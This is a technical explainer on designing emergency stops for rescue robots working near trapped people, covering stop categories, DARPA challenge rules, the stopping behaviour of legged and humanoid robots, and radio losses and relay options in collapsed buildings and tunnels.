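# Emergency stops for autonomous rescue robots working near people and far from their operators

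## Why a rescue robot is hard to stop from a distance

Emergency services send rescue robots into places too dangerous or too narrow for people, such as collapsed buildings, mines, tunnels and fires. Some fit in a backpack and others weigh hundreds of kilograms. Like any machine with moving parts, they can hurt someone, and the usual last safeguard is an emergency stop. This function halts the machine's dangerous motion after one deliberate human action, normally a push on a red button, and keeps it halted until someone resets it. It is commonly called a "kill switch", though that name fits only an emergency stop that cuts power altogether.

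The person with a rescue robot's stop button may be a hundred metres away, behind concrete, looking at a screen, while the robot may be next to someone who cannot get out of its way.

### The emergency stop in a factory

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a typical modern arrangement in which a humanoid robot works in an area with one open side, covered by a light curtain (a set of beams that detects anything crossing it). If a person breaks the beams or someone presses the emergency stop, the robot comes to a balanced standstill. It cannot move again until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop at a control panel.

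In this design, the layout of the workspace and the light curtain provide most of the protection. The curtain triggers a protective stop, which is a halt that sensors or safety circuits start automatically when they detect danger. The emergency stop button is for dangers that the layout and the curtain miss, and ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, treats it as supplementary.

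Even as a backup, the emergency stop button works only because of the conditions in a factory. Someone stands close enough to see a robot arm swing towards a colleague and to reach the button. A wire connects the button to the circuit that halts the motors, so the command arrives almost instantly, and engineers normally design the circuit so that a cut wire also stops the machine. The colleague can also usually step back from the arm.

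### What distance and rubble do to it

A collapsed building has no fences or light curtains, so safety depends more on the emergency stop than it does in a factory. The stop is also less reliable there, because the signal may arrive late or not at all, or the operator may not see that someone needs it.

A rescue robot is hard to stop from a distance partly because rubble can disrupt the radio or cable link that carries the stop command. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues on deployments up to 2006, describes radio inside the rubble of a commercial building as unpredictable and generally nonexistent because of all the steel. It adds that fibre-optic cable is poorly suited to irregular voids and sharp debris. Even so, its lesson from the World Trade Center in 2001 was to replace radio with a cable strong enough to double as a safety rope. One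 robot there, a Solem, lost its wireless connection and stopped in place. Its safety rope then broke while the crew was trying to retrieve it, and the crew never got it back.

That failure was fairly harmless to bystanders because a person was driving the Solem by remote control, and it stood still when no commands came in. A robot that steers itself can keep moving without a radio link. The *Competition Rules* (2021) for an underground robot contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) express interest in highly autonomous systems that can operate over degraded and unreliable links. This is sensible for a search, but it means that losing the link no longer stops the robot by itself. Designers have to add an automatic stop, usually with a heartbeat (a message that the transmitter repeats many times a second to show that the link works) and a timeout (how long the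 robot waits without a heartbeat before it acts as if told to stop).

A stop signal that gets through can still arrive too late. The camera picture has to reach the operator, the operator has to notice the problem and react, and the command has to travel back. Schneider and Wildermuth (2016), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, list a continuous link with low delay as a requirement for every rescue robot, however autonomous. They also favour using other robots as radio relays, which extends the range but can add a little delay at each hop. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, a robot travels 3 metres during a total delay of two seconds.

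The unseen danger is probably the hardest of these problems to engineer away, because even a perfect radio doesn't help an operator who doesn't know that someone is in the way. Murphy and colleagues note that operators in a disaster have no line of sight to the robot, that working through a camera picture is itself tiring, and that the operator has often gone without sleep. In *Robin Murphy* (2025), an interview in Uncrewed Systems Technology, Murphy describes dust that hangs in the air, more dust that the robot kicks up as it moves, and an acidic slurry of concrete dust and water that eats away at the cameras. Her team first assumed that rescue robots would be fully autonomous, but concluded that robot and operator have to share the work, partly because disasters differ so much that the operator must be able to stop and figure out what is going on. That is a good argument for keeping a human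 stop, although it means relying heavily on a tired operator with a dirty camera.

### Who is near the robot

Casualties, the injured or trapped people whom rescuers send the robot to find or help, may be unable to move out of its way, and it may stay close to them for hours. Murphy says in the interview that robots matter most for people trapped more than 20 feet (about 6 metres) from the surface, where other tools fail, and that freeing a survivor takes 10 hours on average. The handbook chapter gives four to ten hours and suggests that a robot could spend that time passing fluids and medication to the person through a narrow tube. Rescuers also have to immobilise a crushed victim's spine before moving them, which suggests that a nudge that would not hurt a factory worker could seriously injure a casualty.

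Rescuers increasingly share the scene with robots. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes an exercise in Virginia in which two drones and three four-legged robots went among two dozen people playing crash victims ten minutes before the medics did. Some of the victims lay on the ground and others staggered about, so even the casualties did not all stay in one place.

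It is easy to overlook the danger to the people who retrieve the robot afterwards. They may not know why it stopped, and it could start moving again when its link comes back or its software recovers. In DARPA's underground contest, only DARPA staff could collect robots left on the course, and DARPA gave this as a reason for requiring an approved emergency stop on the robots.

Schneider and Wildermuth set the general standard that no part of the system should be a risk to operators, rescue personnel or casualties. Meeting it takes different measures for a medic, who can jump aside, than for a person trapped under a slab.

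### What rescue robots do today

People and dogs still do most of the searching. *Four-legged heroes* (Gonzalez and Freitas, 2026) reports that nearly 30,000 first responders, more than 3,300 international rescuers and about 137 search dogs responded after two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. Carnegie Mellon University sent three snake-shaped robots. According to Clubic's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres*, a person steered each robot through a cable with a video-game controller, while software coordinated its body segments. In one building, a robot got 4 to 6 metres into the rubble. The robots found no survivors and remain research prototypes.

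Robots are better established in dangerous work that is less urgent. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tracked research robot with its own published remote stop, gives bomb disposal and the inspection of buildings at risk of collapse as examples of growing use. Fire departments have similar reasons for using robots. According to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), their greatest value to the Los Angeles department is keeping crews out of places they might not survive.

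Commercial rescue robots do less unaided than research robots. In 2016 Schneider and Wildermuth found that rescue robots in practice were either teleoperated, meaning that a person directly controlled their movements from a distance, or semi-autonomous. Robots that could search a whole area by themselves existed only as experiments. Researchers have since made progress with supervised exploration and with assisted driving and grasping, but *Lessons from the Field* (2026), a case study by a German rescue-robot task force, still reports a significant gap between commercial machines and research platforms in these functions.

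The best recent evidence on research robots comes from another DARPA contest, the Triage Challenge, which finished in November 2026. The winners, the University of Maryland's RoboScout team, used drones and three robot dogs. They still drove by hand for almost 40% of each run, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). This mix of manual and autonomous control complicates emergency stops. A person driving a robot by hand is at least watching it. The rest of the time, that person is a supervisor, someone who watches one or more autonomous robots from a distance and can intervene, and may be looking at a different robot when something goes wrong. In the part of the final where teams worked with medics, a crew of five could have up to ten robots and drones active.

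### DARPA's three levels of emergency stop

The two DARPA contests are a useful running example because the agency had to define an acceptable stop for many different robots at once. In the Subterranean Challenge, which held its final in September 2021, robots went through tunnels, city undergrounds and caves to map them and find objects. In the Triage Challenge, which held events in 2024, 2025 and 2026, robots had to find injured people and assess their injuries from a distance. Both contests used the same scheme of three complementary stops. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) carry it over from the 2021 rules with a few changes.

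| Level | Who triggers it | Limit in 2021 | Limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's wireless stop | A team member, from the base station or a portable transmitter | 30 seconds for one robot, 60 seconds for all robots in range | The same |
| Organiser's wireless stop | DARPA staff | 30 seconds | None in the rules; a pause that leaves the power on |
| Button on the robot | Anyone standing beside it | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |

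The limits apply to ground robots and are measured from the trigger to a complete standstill. In 2026 a drone could hover or fly back to its launch point instead, because what a robot should do once stopped depends on the robot. Any robot heavier than 10 kilograms must have an emergency stop button on it. The button must be red, mushroom-shaped and at least 25 millimetres across, and it must latch when pressed and need a twist to release. It is the same kind used in factories, and it works without a radio or camera. Someone has to be within arm's reach to press it, so DARPA asks that recovery personnel be able to reach it easily.

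The team's wireless stop is the one that has to work at a distance. A team must be able to bring all its robots to rest within 60 seconds if they are within communication range, but the requirement does not cover a robot that has driven out of range. DARPA could hardly have demanded more underground. Defense News' *The trouble when military robots go underground* (2020) describes an earlier round in the basement levels of an unfinished nuclear plant, where thick concrete, earth and embedded metal blocked the radio. For the 2021 final, DARPA told teams not to count on teleoperation at all, because the network would probably degrade.

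Losing contact with a robot put few people at risk there. The "survivors" in that earlier round were manikins warmed to body temperature. In the final, only authorised DARPA staff could enter the course during a run, and they carried the transmitter for the organiser's stop. That stop was mainly for recovery, as its official name, "Recovery Wireless E-Stop", indicates.

Robots worked near people in the DARPA Triage Challenge. In 2025, medics and robot teams worked together for the first time (DVIDS, *DARPA Triage Challenge Event 2 Highlights*, 2025). About 500 volunteers played casualties in the 2026 final, according to Infobae, and the scenes included a military compound, a neighbourhood after a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure (Herschbach, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, 2026). The robots kept working after the medics arrived and went back to patients without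 touching them (TecnoAndroid, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

DARPA therefore added a standoff distance, the gap a robot must keep from a person. For ground robots, which could weigh up to 200 kilograms, it was 2 metres. A robot that came closer triggered an emergency stop, and a collision with a casualty ended the run. If a team failed to halt a robot that was out of control or too close to someone, DARPA would now use its own wireless stop, which halted every ground robot on the course. DARPA also warned teams flying or driving autonomously that they would probably not see the whole course from their tent and would have to rely on its spotters.

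The time limit for the team's stop remained 30 seconds, but a ground robot at its speed limit of 5 metres per second crosses a 2-metre gap in 0.4 seconds. The 30 seconds is a maximum, and the 2026 rules also require ground robots to cease all movement immediately. Even so, a robot could meet the time limit and still reach the casualty well before it stopped. The main protection for people was the robot's ability to keep its distance, and DARPA barred any team that could not demonstrate it. The emergency stop was a backup, as it is in the factory.

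Neither contest quite reproduced a collapsed building, where the radio fails in the same place that a person is trapped and cannot move. The Subterranean Challenge had the bad radio conditions but no casualties whom a robot could injure. The Triage Challenge had live people, but DARPA planned its courses to be mainly outdoors, although some casualties were in buildings and basements. A healthy volunteer could also presumably move out of the way of a robot that failed to stop.

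## Decide what the robot should do when it is stopped

An emergency stop can cut the power to a robot's motors, or keep the power on and use the motors to hold the robot still. Either method is meant to put the robot in a safe state, the condition least dangerous to the people nearby. For a factory machine, that usually means no power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that a conventional machine without power coasts or brakes to a harmless standstill, and needs neither energy nor software to stay there. But a rescue robot may be halfway up a staircase, in the air or holding a lump of concrete over someone, and its motors may be all that keeps it or its load from falling.

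### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the definitions from the European version:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest however its weight, momentum and friction allow. The main stop on Athena, the tracked research robot, works this way.
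- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Standard Bots' *Safety* describes a robot arm that slows down under control before it loses motor power and its brakes engage.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on. The "soft" stop in Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* does this to keep the robot's joints from sagging.

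*Stop Category*, a glossary from the manufacturer wenglor, allows only categories 0 and 1 for stopping a machine in an emergency. This excludes category 2, even for robots that would fall without it. The likely reason is that a motor with power can start moving again after a software fault or a stray command.

That restriction is a problem for a robot that needs power to stand. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* tentatively compares its humanoid's balanced standstill to a category 1 stop, but doesn't settle whether the robot later cuts the power. If the power stays on, the stop is category 2 by definition.

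### The least dangerous stop for each robot

The choices in this table are judgements based on how each machine behaves without power. They assume that someone is beside or beneath the robot and may be unable to move.

| Robot | If the power goes at once | Least dangerous stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked, on level ground | It stays put, though an arm may sag | Cut the power |
| Tracked, on stairs | It may roll or slide onto someone below | Hold with the motors, lock the brakes, then cut the power |
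| Four-legged | It drops where it stands | Sit down on clear ground, then cut the power |
| Humanoid | It topples | Stand still under power until people are clear or someone has secured it |
| Arm holding a load | It sags or drops the load | Hold still, on brakes if it has them |
| Arm pressing on a person | Its weight may rest on them | Take the force off, then hold still |
| Drone outdoors | It falls | Hover, then land on empty ground |
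| Drone indoors | It falls | Hover briefly, then land in place, clear of people |

### Tracked robots on stairs

Athena can climb stairs as steep as 45 degrees. At that angle, gravity pulls the 50-kilogram robot down the slope with a force of about 350 newtons, roughly the weight of a 35-kilogram object. The emergency stop cuts power to the tracks and to the flippers, the four movable track arms that help the robot climb. Only friction in the motors, gears and belts then keeps the tracks from turning. Fabian and colleagues tested how steep a staircase Athena could climb, but they do not report whether it stays in place on the stairs without power.

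Athena's handheld transmitter has a second button for a soft stop, which leaves the power on. The soft stop is probably better on a staircase, but an operator who has just seen someone in danger would have to remember that the robot is on a slope and choose the right button. Software could use a tilt sensor to choose instead, but then the stop would depend on that software working. Fabian and colleagues avoided this kind of dependence with the wired buttons on the robot's arm, which can shut off the motors even if the microcontroller on the stop board has failed.

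Brakes that a spring closes when the power is lost would remove most of the dilemma and let one button work on both floors and stairs. They add weight, and the robot should still slow down before they close, because a sudden halt on the way downstairs could tip it forwards.

### Legged robots

Programmers can stop Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in two ways. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes one setting that cuts motor power immediately and another in which the robot tries to halt and sit down first. *Robot Services*, also from Boston Dynamics, warns that cutting power abruptly makes the robot drop, and encourages programmers to let it settle first where possible.

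Sitting down is safe only if nobody is underneath. If Spot is standing over a casualty's legs, it should hold its position until an operator or a rescuer can move it clear. An older Boston Dynamics manual, the *Spot User Guide*, tells people to stay at least 2 metres away on level ground because the robot may fall, but someone trapped under a slab can't move away.

Cutting the power once Spot is sitting makes the robot safer to retrieve. According to Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot*, a powered robot may flail its legs to keep its balance when someone lifts or moves it. Its loose joints can still pinch fingers with the power off, but that is a smaller danger.

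A humanoid is harder to stop safely because it is tall and stands on two feet. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and a safety engineer in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* warns that one without power could fall over and crush someone. Even with the power on, a humanoid can topple if it halts too sharply. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

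In some positions, a humanoid robot can't stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops from many moments in a robot's task and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stance with both feet on the ground, without falling or hitting anything on the way. They used the results to train a neural network that estimates the chance of a successful stop from the robot's current state. If that chance drops too low, the network can trigger the stop early, while the robot can still stay standing.

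*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides how a humanoid robot should respond once a stop command arrives. The software estimates the probability that the robot will end up standing, and a danger score based on its height, tilt and speed. It tries to stop the robot upright only if both estimates have been favourable over the last few readings. Otherwise it switches the joints to damping, so that they resist movement as the robot goes down.

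In simulation, the robot stopped upright in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, which started from poses and speeds recorded from human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the robot's recovery limit was around 2 to 3 metres per second. These results strongly support keeping humanoids slow near people. However, a failure rate of a few per cent is high for a heavy machine standing over a casualty who can't move. The two estimates also depend only on the robot's own body, not on who is nearby, so the software could choose a fall that lands on someone.

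Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, has tried to control where its humanoid falls. According to the article in Mint, the company's founder says the 176-pound (80-kilogram) robot first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. That should help a person beside the robot more than one beneath it. For work close to trapped people, a low robot that can rest on the ground is probably better than a humanoid, which stays upright only as long as its battery and software keep working.

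### New rules for robots that need power to stand

The new guidance in DARPA's Triage Challenge rules of 2 June 2026 requires the organiser's wireless stop to pause a ground robot without cutting its power. DARPA adds that robots that need power to stand should not fall when staff use the stop. The stop halts every ground robot on the course, so if it cut power, using it on one dangerous robot would also make every other legged robot fall, including any standing safely near casualties.

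A pause is a category 2 stop, so staff then have to approach a robot with live motors. To address this, a team can make the button on the robot cut the power, since DARPA does not require that button to leave the power on. Staff could pause the robot from a distance, walk up to it, check that it is sitting or support it, and then press the button.

International standards do not yet fully cover robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, while the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around. In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries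 are involved and hope to publish it around May 2028. The standard was still a committee draft in 2026.

ISO 25785-1, which has not yet been published, will not cover much rescue work. According to ISO, the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely, and it does not cover the hazards of underground use, extreme climates or explosive dust and gas. *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (李, 2026) reports that a separate standard for legged robots has been published, but that standard is for measuring performance, such as how well the robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles.

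### Arms that hold a load or touch a person

Athena's emergency stop cuts the power to its arm as well as its tracks. The arm can reach 1.54 metres and hold 2.9 kilograms at full stretch. A piece of rubble that heavy, falling one metre, would land at about 4.4 metres per second. Fabian and colleagues do not report whether the arm stays up without power. If it sags, pressing one of the wired buttons on it is a small hazard, because the person's hand is right next to the arm.

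The best stop for an arm carrying a load is the category 1 stop in the Standard Bots manual, with brakes that hold the arm once the motors are off. An arm without brakes should hold its position under power until someone has taken the load or cleared the space below.

The same brakes are dangerous if the arm is pressing on a person, because they can lock the arm in that position. Cutting the power to an arm without brakes removes the motors' push, but can leave the arm's weight on the person. It is better for the arm to back off just far enough to remove the force, and then hold still. Athena has a force sensor in its wrist that could help with this, but sensors and software can fail, so rescuers also need a way to release the brakes and move the arm by hand.

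The gripper raises a similar problem. Athena's gripper can squeeze with up to 170 newtons, which is painful if it has closed on a wrist but useful if it is holding up debris. Unless the software can reliably distinguish these cases, the gripper should probably stay as it is until a person decides to open it.

### Drones

Cutting a drone's power makes it fall. From 10 metres up, it would hit the ground at about 14 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour), ignoring air resistance, so a power cut makes sense only as a last resort over empty ground.

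Under DARPA's rules, a drone that the team stops should hover or fly home. It may not land where it is unless the operator tells it to or the team has designated it for indoor flight. This makes sense outdoors, where a drone that comes straight down could land on a casualty. Hovering gives the operator time to find a clear spot, but it drains the battery and keeps the propellers spinning.

Flying home is more dangerous indoors because the drone is likely to hit something on the way. DARPA therefore advises teams to make indoor drones land in place if they lose contact. It also requires indoor drones over 300 grams to have propeller guards, which reduce the harm if a drone comes down near someone.

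### When standing still does harm

A halted robot can block the only way out of a building. Athena is 50 centimetres wide, enough to close a narrow gap in rubble. If its tracks turn freely, a person may be able to push it aside. If brakes or powered motors are holding the tracks, the person has to drag or lift 50 kilograms. DARPA allowed ground robots of up to 200 kilograms. A robot for confined spaces therefore needs handles and a brake release that a person can reach from either end. The release should carry a warning about slopes, since the brakes may be all that is holding the robot on a staircase.

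A robot that stops on top of a casualty leaves its weight on them, whichever stop category it uses. Driving off may drag the tracks across the person, and a legged robot may push down harder as it gets up. If rescuers are close, it is usually safest to keep the robot still and lift it off. But rescuers often need hours to reach a trapped person, and leaving the robot in place that long could do more harm than moving it. When rescuers are that far away, the operator should drive the robot off slowly, by whichever route presses least on the person.

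Stopping can also be dangerous near fire or rising water. Athena carries two lithium polymer battery packs of 210 watt-hours each, and cutting motor power does not protect them. Heat or water damage could start a battery fire next to a casualty.

After a human has triggered an emergency stop, the robot should move again only if a human decides it should. A good way to do this is a slow escape mode that works only while the operator holds down a control. People treat a stopped robot as safe to touch, and a rescuer may be reaching under it if it starts to move by itself. This rule has a drawback, because a robot that moves away by itself when it detects heat, water or a person underneath it could save someone if the operator has lost contact. Designers have more freedom when the robot stopped because it lost the signal, since nobody has ordered it to stay still.

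### Latching and reset

An emergency stop has to latch, meaning it stays in force until someone has checked that movement is safe and reset it. The reset should only allow the robot to move, and a separate command should start the movement. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* traces the ban on automatic restarts to both IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard.

Spot's software requires every device the programmer has registered to control the stop to report that it can reach the robot before the motors can have power. Clearing the stop then allows the motors to switch on, but does not switch them on. Athena's transmitter also requires more than one action. The operator twists one button to release it and uses another to end the stop.

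The latch matters more when the stop came from a lost signal. Suppose an autonomous robot drives behind a concrete wall, loses contact and halts. A rescuer finds it an hour later and reaches underneath to free a track. Another robot then moves to where it can relay the signal. Without a latch, the first robot would start driving to its old destination again with the rescuer's hand in its track. A robot without a latch could also stop and start repeatedly at the edge of radio range. Fabian and colleagues designed Athena to cut motor power when its stop messages cease, but they do not specify whether the power stays off when the messages resume.

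To prevent such restarts, the latch has to be on the robot, because a transmitter can't keep the robot stopped if its signal doesn't get through. The latch should also survive a reboot, and resetting it should delete any commands left over from before the stop. These precautions are especially important for a category 2 stop, after which nobody has to switch the motors back on before the robot resumes work. Brooks Automation lists this as an advantage, but it also removes one of the barriers to an accidental restart.

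A remote reset is riskier than one in a factory, where the person at the control panel can usually see the machine. DARPA reduces the risk by requiring a ground robot to stay still after the team's stop until an operator takes manual control, so that a person drives its first movements. The operator should also look through the cameras and ask anyone nearby whether they are clear of the robot.

Requiring someone to reset the robot in person would be safer still, but could mean losing any robot that halts where nobody can reach it. A reasonable compromise is to allow a remote reset after a remote stop or a lost signal, but not after someone has pressed the button on the robot, because that person may still be within arm's reach. DARPA's buttons suit this arrangement, since only a person beside the robot can release them.

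## Get the stop signal into a collapsed building

A wireless stop works only if enough of the transmitter's power reaches the robot. Even in open air, a radio signal spreads out, so doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. Concrete and rock absorb some of the signal, and steel reflects it. Closely spaced reinforcing bars can block most of it. Reflections reach the robot by several paths and can cancel one another, so the signal may be good in one spot and almost absent a short distance away.

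Engineers state the loss in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB of loss divides the power by ten, so a loss of 30 dB leaves a thousandth of the power and 60 dB leaves a millionth. Radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance, so an extra 60 dB of loss cuts a radio's range to about a thousandth.

### Losses in demolished buildings

Engineers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured these losses by leaving transmitters in buildings that demolition crews were about to blow up. They recorded the signals from outside before, during and after each collapse, at frequencies from about 50 megahertz (MHz) to 1.8 gigahertz (GHz).

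One of the buildings was a high-rise apartment block near New Orleans. *Radio Propagation Measurements During a Building Collapse* (Holloway, Koepke and colleagues) reports that the standing block weakened signals by up to 50 dB, and that signals dropped by 50 to 70 dB once most of the block lay on top of the transmitters. The team's later report, *Propagation and Detection of Radio Signals Before, During, and After the Implosion* (2006), gives 60 to 80 dB for the same collapse.

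That report is mainly about a convention centre in Washington, demolished in December 2004. While the building stood, its concrete and steel weakened signals by an average of 58 to 69 dB. The rubble then caused a loss of at least 30 to 40 dB. The true figure may be higher, because in several cases the receivers picked up only noise. Some signals became stronger during the collapse. Holloway and colleagues think the rubble did less than they expected because the standing building already blocked so much, and because the pile had large voids.

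It is therefore hard to state a useful range for a rescue robot's stop signal. Losses inside the standing convention centre had a standard deviation of 11 to 15 dB, so moving from one place to another commonly changed the received power by a factor of 13 to 30. A successful test at the edge of the pile is weak evidence that the stop will work in the next void. The transmitters in these experiments were inside and the receivers outside, but the loss along a given path is the same in both directions, so the figures also apply to a stop command going in.

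The engineers also tried using metal in the rubble as an antenna. Before the convention centre came down, they laid steel cables through it to imitate the pipes and wires that stick out of a collapsed building. Afterwards they could pick up every buried transmitter, either by connecting a receiver to a cable or by holding a directional antenna close to one. The directional antenna generally worked better. An operator could do the reverse and aim the stop transmitter at a pipe that leads into the pile. Real debris would probably work less well than an unbroken cable, so this method is better kept as a fallback for when the normal link is failing.

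### Why the picture fails before the stop command

In March 2007, NIST engineers and a New York fire lieutenant tested a commercial robot in a disused silica mine in California. The tunnel was roughly 2 metres wide, with a right-angled bend 100 metres in (Remley, Koepke and colleagues, *Wireless Communications in Tunnels for Urban Search and Rescue Robots*). The operator stayed at the entrance while others wheeled the robot past the bend on a cart. Every 10 metres, the operator checked the picture from the robot and tried to move its arm.

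The video was good at 110 metres, intermittent at 120 and gone at 150. The arm still responded normally at 150 metres, but from 160 metres the commands arrived late or intermittently, and at 205 metres they stopped getting through. The video transmitter was four times as powerful as the control transmitter, so a weaker transmitter does not explain why the video failed first.

The amount of data explains this. Shannon's formula for the maximum capacity of a radio channel is *C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the channel width in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Remley and colleagues estimated that the video was equivalent to about 12 million bits per second in a channel 4.2 MHz wide. Even at the theoretical limit, this requires a signal about six times as strong as the noise. A 20-byte stop message sent 20 times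 a second needs only 3,200 bits per second. In the same channel, it could in theory get through on a signal 12,000 times weaker than the video needs. Real radios do not get near this limit, but slow links still work much further into a building.

For about 50 metres of that tunnel, an operator could have stopped the robot but could not have seen whether it needed stopping. Commands also arrived late, probably because the radios were losing messages and resending them. If people may be nearby, the operator should stop the robot when the picture starts to break up, while the command still gets through quickly.

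Frequency also affects how far a signal travels, and lower is not always better. In the mine, signals at 50 and 162 MHz faded quickly, while one at 448 MHz carried further. A tunnel can guide radio waves, but only if the wavelength is well below the tunnel's width. At 50 MHz the wavelength is 6 metres, three times the width of this tunnel. At very high frequencies, ordinary spreading and any tilt in the tunnel cause larger losses. In the team's model, the best frequencies for this mine were about 400 MHz to 1 GHz, and NIST gives 400 to 800 MHz for a typical subway. The best frequencies depend on the tunnel's size, walls and roughness, so a crew cannot assume the same ones will work best in rubble.

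### Interference from other robots

A radio link can also fail in the open because of interference from other radios. In August 2006, NIST tested 14 rescue robots at a fire academy in Maryland, on fairly open ground with only a few large buildings. *Standards Development for Wireless Communications for Urban Search and Rescue Robots*, by Remley, Koepke and colleagues, reports that interference caused trouble for 10 of them. One robot lost its video just short of 150 metres, when a nearby Wi-Fi signal became much stronger than its own. Transmitters near 1.76 GHz knocked out video links at 2.4 GHz, even though the two frequencies are far apart.

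Those radios are two decades old, and several sent analogue video, which a new robot would be unlikely to use. But the cause remains. Most of the robots used unlicensed bands, which anyone may use without coordinating, and a modern rescue can involve many robots and drones as well as everybody's phones.

Raising the transmit power is a poor remedy because it drains the battery and worsens interference for everyone else. Remley and colleagues suggest moving control signals to the licensed channels that emergency services already have. This is easier for a stop signal than for video, because a stop signal fits into a narrow voice channel.

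### A separate radio for the stop

If a stop command shares a radio with the cameras, it may have to wait behind the video. A separate radio avoids this and can use a lower frequency and a slower signal than video would allow.

DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) required teams in its underground contest to fit a small receiver that DARPA supplied for the organiser's emergency stop. The receiver weighs 9 grams and typically draws about a hundredth of a watt. It hops between frequencies from 902 to 928 MHz, so interference on one frequency blocks only some messages. Teams had to leave at least 90% of the antenna's length exposed to the air; a robot's own metal body can block the signal.

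The radio reaches up to about 9 miles (14 kilometres) with a clear line of sight. By the rule above, rubble that weakens the signal by 60 dB would cut that to around 14 metres. The shorter range mattered less to DARPA than it would to a rescue crew, because DARPA's staff carried the transmitter into the course.

Designers should not copy the receiver's output signal, which stays low in normal operation and goes high only when a stop command arrives. Because the output is also low when the receiver is out of range, the robot cannot distinguish a lost link from the absence of a stop command. Restarting the receiver also clears a stop that is already in force. In Athena's circuit, by contrast, the remote receiver has to hold a signal high to keep the motors on, so the motors lose power if the receiver does.

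The European rescue-robot project ICARUS used a slow, long-range digital radio for basic communication between robots and control stations, and a fast Wi-Fi network to link the teams (Sanchez, Cordero and colleagues, *Tactical Communications for Cooperative SAR Robot Missions*, 2017). Each message carried a priority so that urgent ones could go first. The project aimed for a range of 1.5 kilometres outdoors, 500 metres indoors and 100 metres in rubble.

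### Relays and mesh networks

A relay receives a signal and resends it at full strength. The best place for one is often a corner. When Remley and colleagues modelled the mine, they allowed 40 dB for the single right-angled bend, which is a loss of 99.99% of the signal's power. A relay at the bend with a clear line of sight down both arms of the tunnel would avoid that loss.

Robots can drop relays as they go, or act as relays themselves. In a mesh network, each radio can pass on messages for the others, so a message may have another route if one relay fails. Along a single narrow passage there is usually no other route, so one crushed relay cuts off every robot beyond it. Relays also take up space on the robot, and their batteries have to outlast a rescue that may take ten hours.

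The larger problem for an emergency stop is that robots may leave the network on purpose. Team CoSTAR, a group led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, entered DARPA's underground contest with robots that built a mesh network and then explored beyond it. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robots worked there without any communication and later returned to the mesh or to agreed meeting points to exchange information. This lets them search a much larger area, but nobody can stop them remotely until they come back. Near possible casualties, a robot should lay another relay before it goes further, or move only as far as it can keep people safe using its own sensors.

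ICARUS aimed to hand a robot from one team to another on a shared mesh within 30 seconds. A handover that long may be fine for video, but the old team's stop should keep working until the new team has tested its own.

### Private 5G

A crew can bring its own 5G base station to a disaster instead of relying on a phone company's network, which may be damaged or overloaded. Researchers at the University of Málaga tried this in exercises with Spanish emergency services. *Strengthening Multi-Robot Systems for SAR* (Bravo-Arrabal, Vázquez-Martín and colleagues, 2025) reports delays below 19 milliseconds while a robot sent map data at about 53 million bits per second. Engineers can also divide a 5G network into "slices", each with reserved capacity, so a stop command would not have to compete with the map data.

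5G has very little delay, but its signal still has to get through the concrete. In an exercise in a storm-water tunnel, the coordinator lost the camera feeds when the robot entered areas without a signal. A soldier from Spain's Military Emergency Unit then had to press a button on the robot to make it follow the soldier. Private 5G also takes much more work than a small stop radio, since somebody has to transport, power and configure the base station. It makes most sense when a crew already needs it for video and maps, and even then the stop signal should have another route to the robot.

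### The cable and the loss of Quince

A cable avoids most of the radio loss and interference, but it can cause other problems. The best-known example is Quince, a tracked Japanese robot that surveyed the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

Quince needed a cable because radio signals did not reach it inside the reactor buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On 20 October 2011, during its sixth mission, it climbed to the top floor of the unit 2 building. The cable snagged on the way back, and the damage left Quince stranded on the third floor. The Japan Times' *Upgraded Quince robots ready for second foray* (2012) put the cost of developing two replacements at ¥15 million to ¥20 million.

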